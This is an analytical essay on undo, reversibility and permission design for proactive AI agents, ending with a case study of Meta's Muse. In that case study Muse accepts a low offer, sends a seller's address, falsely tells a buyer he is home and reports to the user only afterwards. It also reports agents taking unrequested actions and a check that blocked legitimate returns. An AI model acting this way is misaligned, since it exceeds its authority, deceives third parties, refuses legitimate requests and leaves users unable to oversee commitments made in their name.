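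- Idempotent actions change nothing, such as reading a calendar. The name is loose, because in computing an idempotent operation is one that has the same effect however often it runs. Setting a thermostat to 20°C twice is idempotent, but it still heats the room.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a file reverses creating it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a second action can leave things in an acceptable state. A traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee.
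- Irreversible actions have no acceptable compensation. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of a file.

Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the burden of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows designers why the agent's tools matter. A mail tool that holds messages for ten minutes gives the user time to stop one, whereas a better language model can't recall an email that has been sent.

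In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The kind of action alone therefore doesn't determine which of their five classes it belongs to, one of which is for actions that are hard to recover from.

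| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
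| Irreversible | No action is enough | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Undoing even a calendar change requires authority over the meeting. If the Friday user organised the meeting, she or her assistant can move it back. If a colleague organised it and agreed to the assistant's new time, only the colleague can move it back, so the user's undo button would send the colleague a request.

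Whether an action can be undone also depends on when the user learns of it. If a hotel allows free cancellation until Thursday evening, an assistant can cancel a booking at no charge on Wednesday but may not be able to cancel it at all on Friday. A notice that reaches the user on Friday morning, however clear, may be too late for her to undo the booking.

The two papers would probably classify the Friday email differently. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can issue a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction fixes the attendees' plans, but they still know what the first email told them. The assistant should therefore treat the email as irreversible when deciding whether to send it, and as compensable after sending it.

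Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for changes that incidentally send notifications, classifying them by whether someone can restore the change itself. Calendar software often notifies attendees when a meeting moves, so the Friday move could count as restorable even though six people have heard about it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. An assistant that acts unasked should consider the notifications when judging whether an action can be undone, since they may do more harm than the move.

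### Sagas

Moving a meeting takes several steps, and databases have a method for reversing such sequences. A database normally groups changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. That is impractical for a job that lasts for hours or spans several companies' systems, because other users would have to wait for it to finish. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, in which each step takes effect and becomes visible to others as soon as it finishes. The designer pairs each step with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order.

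The Friday move could be a saga with four steps.

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve an hour on Monday | Release the hour |
| 2. Move the calendar entry to Monday | Restore the Friday entry |
| 3. Email the six attendees | Email them a correction |
| 4. Book a room for Monday | Cancel the room |

If no room is free at step 4, the software sends the correction, restores the Friday entry and releases the Monday hour. It would be better for the software to book the room before sending the email, so that a failed booking wouldn't disturb the attendees. Zhai and colleagues likewise suggest delaying irreversible steps.

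A saga compensates when a step fails, but in the original Friday example every step succeeds. The move was based on a wrong belief, and that produces no error message. Only the user can start the reversal, perhaps days later, so the assistant has to keep whatever it needs to undo the move after the job is finished.

Some designs discard those means too early for this purpose. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, builds each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second acts, and the third can restore the earlier state. Saving has to come first because the action may destroy the information, as when an agent deletes a database or overwrites a meeting's old time. But *CoAgent* clears the saved material when the agent's session commits its work, on the assumption that no undo will follow. The Friday user might not open her calendar until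 the next morning, when that material could already be gone.

Designers also have to decide what to assume about a tool with no known compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) assumes that such a tool has no side effects, so a rollback would skip the sent email if nobody had registered a correction for the email tool. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses the safer default of treating unrecognised actions as irreversible.

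Recovery can also repeat an action. If the connection drops just after the assistant sends an email, it may not know whether the message went out, and retrying without checking could send a second copy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint carries the same risk unless the system records which external actions it has already taken. The restored agent may word its request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new.

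Zhai and colleagues tested a related method for users who change their minds in the middle of a task. Their software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, reverses or compensates for the work from that point on, and replans the rest. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting over. A language model rated the results at 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting over and 2.78 for continuing without repair. The software processed more tokens per run than a restart did, about 137,000 compared with 117,000.

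### Repairing each effect of the Friday move

The Friday user needs several repairs, and they have different limits.

| Effect | Repair | Time limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Restore the old time | Until something else fills the hour | Nothing in her own calendar |
| Emails | Send a correction | Before attendees change their plans | Two messages and some confusion |
| Attendees' knowledge | None | None | They may think she avoids Fridays |
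| Inferred preference | Correct or delete it | Before the next Friday invitation | The two declines that led to it |
| Other actions based on the preference | Find each one and repair it by its own class | Varies | Varies |

Restoring the assistant's memory to its state before the move would leave the preference in place, because the assistant already held it then. It would also erase the record that she reversed the move, which is evidence against the preference. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) avoids that loss by restoring its agents' environment to a checkpoint while keeping reusable lessons from the failed attempt. It also discards statements that were true only before the restoration, such as "the meeting is on Monday".

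The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. In the month before she noticed, the assistant might also have declined a Friday workshop, told a client's scheduling software that she was unavailable, and inferred that she works a four-day week. Deleting "she wants Fridays free" would not undo any of these.

### A log that links actions to beliefs

To find those actions, the assistant needs a log of why it took each one. An entry for the Friday move might contain the following.

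| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Moved the project meeting from Friday 10:00 to Monday 10:00 and emailed six attendees |
| Triggering inference | Belief 17, "wants Fridays free", at 64% confidence |
| Source observations | Two declined Friday invitations, with links |
| Earlier state | Saved copy of the calendar entry |
| Inverse | Restore the entry; send a correction to the same six people |
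| Who can reverse it | The user, or the assistant with her permission |
| Deadline | Thursday 17:00, when the Friday room booking lapses |

If the user rejects belief 17, the software can search for every action and every further belief that cites it. It should search before deleting the belief, or it may lose the links to them. It should then show her the list and let her choose what to undo, because she may be glad that it declined the workshop.

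The software can also follow the links from evidence to beliefs. If she explains that one of the two invitations she declined clashed with a dental appointment, it can find every belief that used that decline as evidence and reconsider each one.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of such records as central in *Always-On Agents*, because an agent that hasn't saved the means of reversing an action when it acts can't reverse it later. The record should also come from the software that carries out the actions, since a language model may describe them inaccurately. For agents that operate apps through the screen, *Task-State Governance* (2026) accordingly builds compensation plans only from the history of committed actions.

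People other than the user may need the log too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a company can promise to review complaints about its agent even when the person complaining cannot identify the action. If the Friday email included a reference to its log entry, an attendee could report the mistake before the user noticed it.

### Joining "why" to "undo"

PervasiveCrystal, an early system for rooms full of sensors and displays, let people ask why something had happened and undo it in the same window. In *PervasiveCrystal*, Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues give the example of a museum visitor who waves at a screen to start a film, and the lights go out. He opens a menu of recent events, picks "Why did the lights go out?" and reads that the lights went out because a film started playing, and that the film started because the camera sensed motion. One button beside the answer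 turns the lights back on, and another opens a panel for adjusting them.

The system could undo an action because each rule had four parts: an event, a condition, an action and an inverse action. When a rule ran, the software saved the relevant state of the room and passed it to the inverse action if the visitor asked for an undo. For "why not" questions, the undo button became a "do" button, so a visitor whose film hadn't started could start it.

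Vermeulen and colleagues tested a first version of their system with five people in a museum room. All five found the causes of what had happened, and three controlled the room without hints. The menu filled up quickly when the motion sensor fired repeatedly. People also found it hard to predict what the buttons labelled "undo" and "do" would do, so the team replaced those labels with specific ones such as "Turn on lights".

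That change matters more for an assistant that has beliefs about its user. Turning the lights back on left the museum's rule in place, so the lights would go out again at the next film. A plain "Undo" beside the Friday meeting could mean restoring the meeting, telling the attendees about the correction or dropping the belief that the user wants Fridays free. The assistant could instead show three buttons labelled "Move back to Friday", "Tell the six attendees" and "Stop keeping Fridays free". The museum's rules were also simpler to explain, because developers had written and labelled each one and the system could not handle machine learning.

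### When later changes depend on the action

An action is hardest to undo when others have followed it, because they may rely on its effects. *Baseline* (2025), a system for tracking versions of data, describes selective undo as producing the result that would have occurred without one past operation but with all the later ones.

Suppose the user accepted a client call in the Friday hour that opened up when the assistant moved the meeting. Selective undo would put the meeting back and leave her double-booked. Rolling back everything since the move would avoid the clash but remove a call she wanted. Zhai and colleagues' method of reversing everything after the first conflict suits a single task that lasts a few minutes, but not a calendar people have used for a week.

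Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, then somebody else edited it, and then the researchers tried to remove the agent's edit.

| Recovery method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
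| Merge the versions | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file alone |

Each result held for all four versions of the file. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that checked only for the original state would have counted the undo as successful despite the lost row.

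For the Friday meeting, the equivalent of merging is to restore only that calendar entry. If the hour is no longer free, the assistant should show the user both commitments and ask which to keep.

### How well undo works in practice

Researchers have rarely measured how well rollback works. In their June survey, Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while 27, or about 6%, provided any means of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues had deliberately searched for work on rollback, so their search is unlikely to explain the gap. The 27 also include works that only restore an agent's memory or compensate for an unfinished task, so even fewer deal with a payment or message that has already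 been sent.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on 36 workflows, including messaging and payments, and measures recovery separately from task performance. Waghmare and Sufi found that even for closing a browser tab, how much could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox setups they tested but not in Safari, and it recovered nothing from a rich text editor in any of them.

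Their catalogue of 536 agent tools suggests that exact undo is uncommon. It labels 203 tools as changing something, and only 31 of those as restorable. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and rated only two as restorable. His ratings matched the catalogue's labels for 75 of the 148 tools he rated, so even people who helped write the definitions can apply them differently.

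Checking reversibility before each action has had mixed results. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see where their check would have paused for approval. In 29 runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent, the check would have stopped the harmful action every time, while a simple rule of asking before any change would have stopped it 18 times. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the check would have interrupted 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. But all 11 extra catches came from treating web browsing as a possible leak. When browsing was treated as ordinary reading, the check caught the same 18 as the simple rule and interrupted only four fewer times. On this evidence, sorting actions by reversibility barely reduces the number of interruptions.

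*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks actions that can't be reversed or compensated for well enough. For each tool, an expert lists a way to reverse or compensate for its effects and scores it between 0 and 1. A compensation that the expert is 95% confident in and that loses 10% of the value scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and *POLAR* blocks anything below 0.8.

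Kang and colleagues tried this with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one retail agent fell from 0.46 to 0.21. In retail, the check most often blocked the tools for returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. Finding inverses did not clearly explain the gains. In one airline test, the full version raised the score by 0.080, while a version with no usable inverses, which refused nearly every change, raised it by 0.087.

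An assistant therefore has little reason to refuse a customer's request just because no operation reverses the requested action. A proactive assistant has more reason to hold back in that case, because nobody has asked it to act and it can still suggest the action.

### Previews, delays and the limits of asking

A preview shows the user what an action will change before the agent takes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a dry run, in which the agent simulates its plan and displays the result for approval. It also recommends a log with an undo button for each reversible action. With a preview, the user can stop an email that could not be recalled once sent, but unlike undo, a preview takes some of the user's attention even when the agent has guessed correctly.

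People soon stop reading such requests closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Hyrax reports a more telling test, in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier stopped 89% overall. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with that classifier.

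Prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not made the consequences clear.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied more everyday actions. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions.

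Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the extras they were asked about. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, since Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately and its members saw only the actions covered by their "ask" rules.

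Yan counts these approvals as failures of protection, but proactive assistants are meant to offer actions that users didn't request, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. We can't tell from the approvals who welcomed the action and who clicked carelessly. People were somewhat selective, though. Among those asked about everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

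Asking fewer, more substantial questions may get better answers. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also show users more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and before-and-after comparisons give users the most information, while most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command. The Friday assistant could ask once whether to keep Fridays free and list the meetings it would move, instead of asking about each meeting separately.

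When the assistant asks, it should also tell the user what they could reverse afterwards, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes for permission prompts generally. "You can move this back until Thursday at five" calls for less care than "Six people will get this email, and you can't recall it." Such a warning is useless once the action can't be stopped or undone. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), an agent went ahead with cancellations even though another record also matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

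Delayed execution combines a preview with undo. The assistant could mark the meeting as moving to Monday in the user's own calendar, reserve the Monday hour, and hold the email until four o'clock. Until then she can fully reverse everything, because no colleague has heard about the change. In the earlier calculation of when to act, the email made a mistake more harmful, and the delay removes that added harm. But the attendees get less notice, and someone else may take the last free room while the email is on hold.

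Delaying an action protects the user only if she checks it before the delay ends, so the assistant needs a rule for what to do if she hasn't. It can go ahead with a change that only she can see and that she can fully reverse, such as moving a reminder to the afternoon. It should leave an email to six colleagues as a draft, because her silence may mean only that she was in meetings.

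## Personal agents in use in 2026

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's address without telling Robb. He still didn't know about the deal when the buyer came to his home in Toronto in late September 2026 to collect the keyboard.

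### The keyboard sale

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the evening based on a screenshot of Muse's message to Robb.

1. Muse had accepted a price that Robb later called "lowball" and arranged a pickup.
2. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages.
3. At 9:27, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" He was out.
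4. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.
5. Muse apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.
6. Late that night, Muse told Robb what had happened. He instructed it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one has some support. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes.

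It is less clear whether Muse gave the address to anyone else. Robb wrote in his first post that Muse "told people my address", and Landymore (2026) also used the plural in *Man Says Meta's Muse AI Gave His Home Address Out to Strangers*. But the detailed accounts describe only one buyer, and none reports that Muse shared the address again after Robb's instruction.

### What Robb had authorised

Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without prompting him each time. He thought Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing his address.

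| Part of the sale | What Robb had approved | What Muse did |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from buyers | Automatic replies | Replied |
| Address | Its use as a pickup location, in a template he didn't realise the permission covered | Sent it to the buyer |
| Price | No separate approval reported | Accepted a low offer |
| Visit | No separate approval reported | Arranged a pickup |
| Whether he was home | No separate approval reported | Told the buyer he was there |

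The case therefore concerns inferred permission more than learned preferences. Robb had listed the keyboard, so Muse didn't have to guess whether he wanted to sell it. Even a perfect record of his preferences would not have shown whether Muse was allowed to commit him to a meeting. *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026) identifies the general risk that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or arrange a meeting in person.

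Tang and colleagues' separate ledger of permissions would not have prevented this by itself, because Robb did consent when he chose "Allow Always". But his permission covered a type of message, regardless of whether the message answered a question, accepted an offer, revealed an address or made a false statement. His situation also resembled a pilot's mode error, since he expected Muse to ask when his earlier choice had set it to act.

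Meta describes separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases. But Muse already had permission to send Marketplace replies, and a reply that accepts an offer can commit the user as much as an email can. Designers could avoid this gap by basing permissions on a message's effects, as in the following example.

| Effect of the reply | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Says that the item is available | Send without asking |
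| Accepts an offer | Send if the price meets the user's minimum |
| Gives a home address | Ask for each buyer |
| Agrees to a meeting | Ask, unless the time falls within hours the user has set aside |
| Says that the user is home | Send only if the user has just confirmed it |

Muse could have followed these rules without asking Robb five questions. It could have asked once, "This buyer wants to collect the keyboard at 9:15 tonight. Accept the offer and send your address?" The software would still have to recognise what each draft message does, which it would sometimes get wrong, and it should ask when it can't tell.

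### When Robb could still have stopped it

Robb could have prevented all of this before Muse replied to the buyer. Once Muse had sent the address, he couldn't take it back, but he could still have cancelled the visit. After the buyer arrived, he could have apologised and explained that nobody was home. Muse told him only after the buyer had gone away and given him a negative rating.

If Muse had notified the user when it agreed to the pickup, the user could still have cancelled. The notice should have included the price, the time, the information disclosed and a button to cancel the visit.

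The false message at 9:27 made matters worse by giving the buyer a reason to keep waiting, and he stayed another 11 minutes. He might have doubted the claim if he had known that software was answering. This supports Bellotti and Edwards's principle that a system should disclose who is acting. Muse shouldn't have made the claim at all without evidence of where Robb was.

Muse's apology was compensation, but it was also another message sent in Robb's name before he knew anything had gone wrong. It offered the buyer a second attempt, though the problem was that Muse had no permission for the first. An assistant can reasonably send an immediate correction, such as "He isn't home, please don't wait", to limit the harm, but it should leave any new commitment to the user.

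### Meta's response

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first said that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar past cases, Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had shown up.

Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb's screenshots and account could not establish whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Meta's review later found "no breach of privacy controls", according to Singleton. Robb's explanation that the address went out under the "always allow" setting fits that finding.

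But the finding does not fully answer the question Robb raised, because users can misunderstand what the controls allow even when the controls work as Meta built them. Robb said that Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer, which would address his misunderstanding. A clearer prompt would help most if it listed the consequences, such as "Muse can give buyers your address and agree to pickups without asking you". Meta could test the wording by asking people who have just chosen "Allow Always" what Muse may now do.

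Arntz advises users to treat the setup screen as a security review and give an agent the least access it needs. For example, someone who only wants help with wording shouldn't enable automatic sending. Users can follow this sensible advice only if the screen shows them what they are approving. Even Robb, who reviews technology for a living, misjudged the setting.

On another of Robb's listings, Muse also seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. A better prompt wouldn't have solved this problem, because Robb had already stated the limit. A model that can disregard a stated minimum may also disregard an instruction to check before arranging a pickup.

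Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits outside the model. If the agent must enter each price in a separate field, a simple check can block anything below the minimum. This is harder when the agent negotiates in free text, since "he might go a bit lower" contains no number. A pickup rule is hard to enforce for the same reason, unless the software holds every message that proposes a meeting.

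Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he would consider enabling it again. Like the Nest owner who turned off Auto-Away, he dealt with a specific failure by giving up most of the service. Separate permissions might have let him stop pickups but keep automatic answers to questions.

### Controls over access and memory

Because Muse and OpenAI's Dots run on dedicated cloud computers, they can act when the user isn't looking. Closing the Muse app doesn't stop the agent, so users need to know where to pause its work or withdraw its permissions.

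Muse asks for permission to access users' apps and information. Users can manage those permissions, review the agent's actions, and delete their message history and other information. The action review would have helped Robb only if he had opened it before the buyer arrived.

An agent may also keep conclusions it drew from a message after the user deletes that message. Meta says that Muse learns about its users and the people they interact with from public information as well as from what users choose to share. Muse could therefore relearn something from public information after the user clears the history.

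Users of Dots can stop it from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. They can also ask OpenAI for access to their personal information, or ask it to correct or delete that information, although their rights vary by location. Such a request might eventually remove a wrong inference about the user's Fridays, but to stop the agent from moving a meeting this afternoon, the user needs a correction that takes effect before the agent's next action.

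Turning off a connection does not undo the access it allowed. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the full transaction history in less than a second. The user can withdraw access afterwards, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen.

An agent could reduce the problem by requesting less data at the start. For example, to check whether a refund has arrived, it needs only the past few weeks of transactions from one shop. If the bank can supply only the entire history, the permission prompt should state this before the user agrees.

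The user's consent doesn't cover everyone whose information the agent reads. Veronica Rivera, an assistant professor at Georgia Tech, observed that an agent with access to an inbox can read messages from friends and family who may never have agreed to it. If an assistant infers from a friend's email that the friend is ill, the friend has no memory page where they can find or correct that inference.

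### A dispute over what the user approved

In another case, the user and Meta disagreed about whether he had given permission. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in" and that a user would have to turn on both a Mac security setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions.

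Stone's description of how the Messages integration is supposed to work doesn't establish what happened on Aten's computer. Notifications might have reached Muse another way, such as through screen access, or Aten might have enabled something without realising it. A record of each permission, with the time and the exact prompt the user saw, could help decide between these explanations. Robb and Meta traced the disclosure of his address to a particular setting by examining the activity together.

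Such a record would be more convincing if the operating system kept it, since the agent's developer has an interest in the outcome. The operating system can also block access the agent should not have. On October 2, Apple said it would add Mac controls because agents could reach mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It did not name any developer or agent.

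Controls at that level can stop an agent from reading Messages, but they can't easily screen what it writes once it has permission to send. A Mac could correctly allow Muse to use a Marketplace account with no way to detect that Robb wanted to approve pickups himself. The agent's own permissions would still have to require his approval.

### What incident reports can show

Robb's case alone is enough to show that a standing permission to reply can lead to a visit the user doesn't know about. The sequence of events is also documented well enough to suggest specific fixes, such as separate approval for pickups and an earlier notice.

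A single news story about Robb's unwanted visit can't establish how often such visits happen. Arntz relays a report that people downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week. Robb's could have been the only unwanted visit, or one of 3,000 if one in 1,000 downloads led to one. Robb also had an audience for his complaint, whereas another seller might have apologised to the buyer and told nobody.

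Downloads are a poor base for the calculation because many users never sell anything. The relevant rate is the share of agent-arranged pickups that the seller didn't know about. Singleton mentioned similar past reports, which suggests that Robb was not the first to complain, but Singleton didn't say how many there had been or what they involved.

Meta could also miss the problem in its own investigations. If it counts only breaches of its privacy controls, it would not count Robb's case, even though a stranger came to his home without his knowledge. To measure automation surprises, Meta would have to ask users what they expected.

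For example, Meta could select agent-arranged pickups at random and ask each seller, well before the buyer is due, whether they know about the visit. Asking early would also give surprised sellers time to cancel. To be 95% confident that fewer than one pickup in 1,000 was a surprise, Meta would need about 3,000 sampled pickups with no surprises. It would also need to separately count the sellers who didn't reply.
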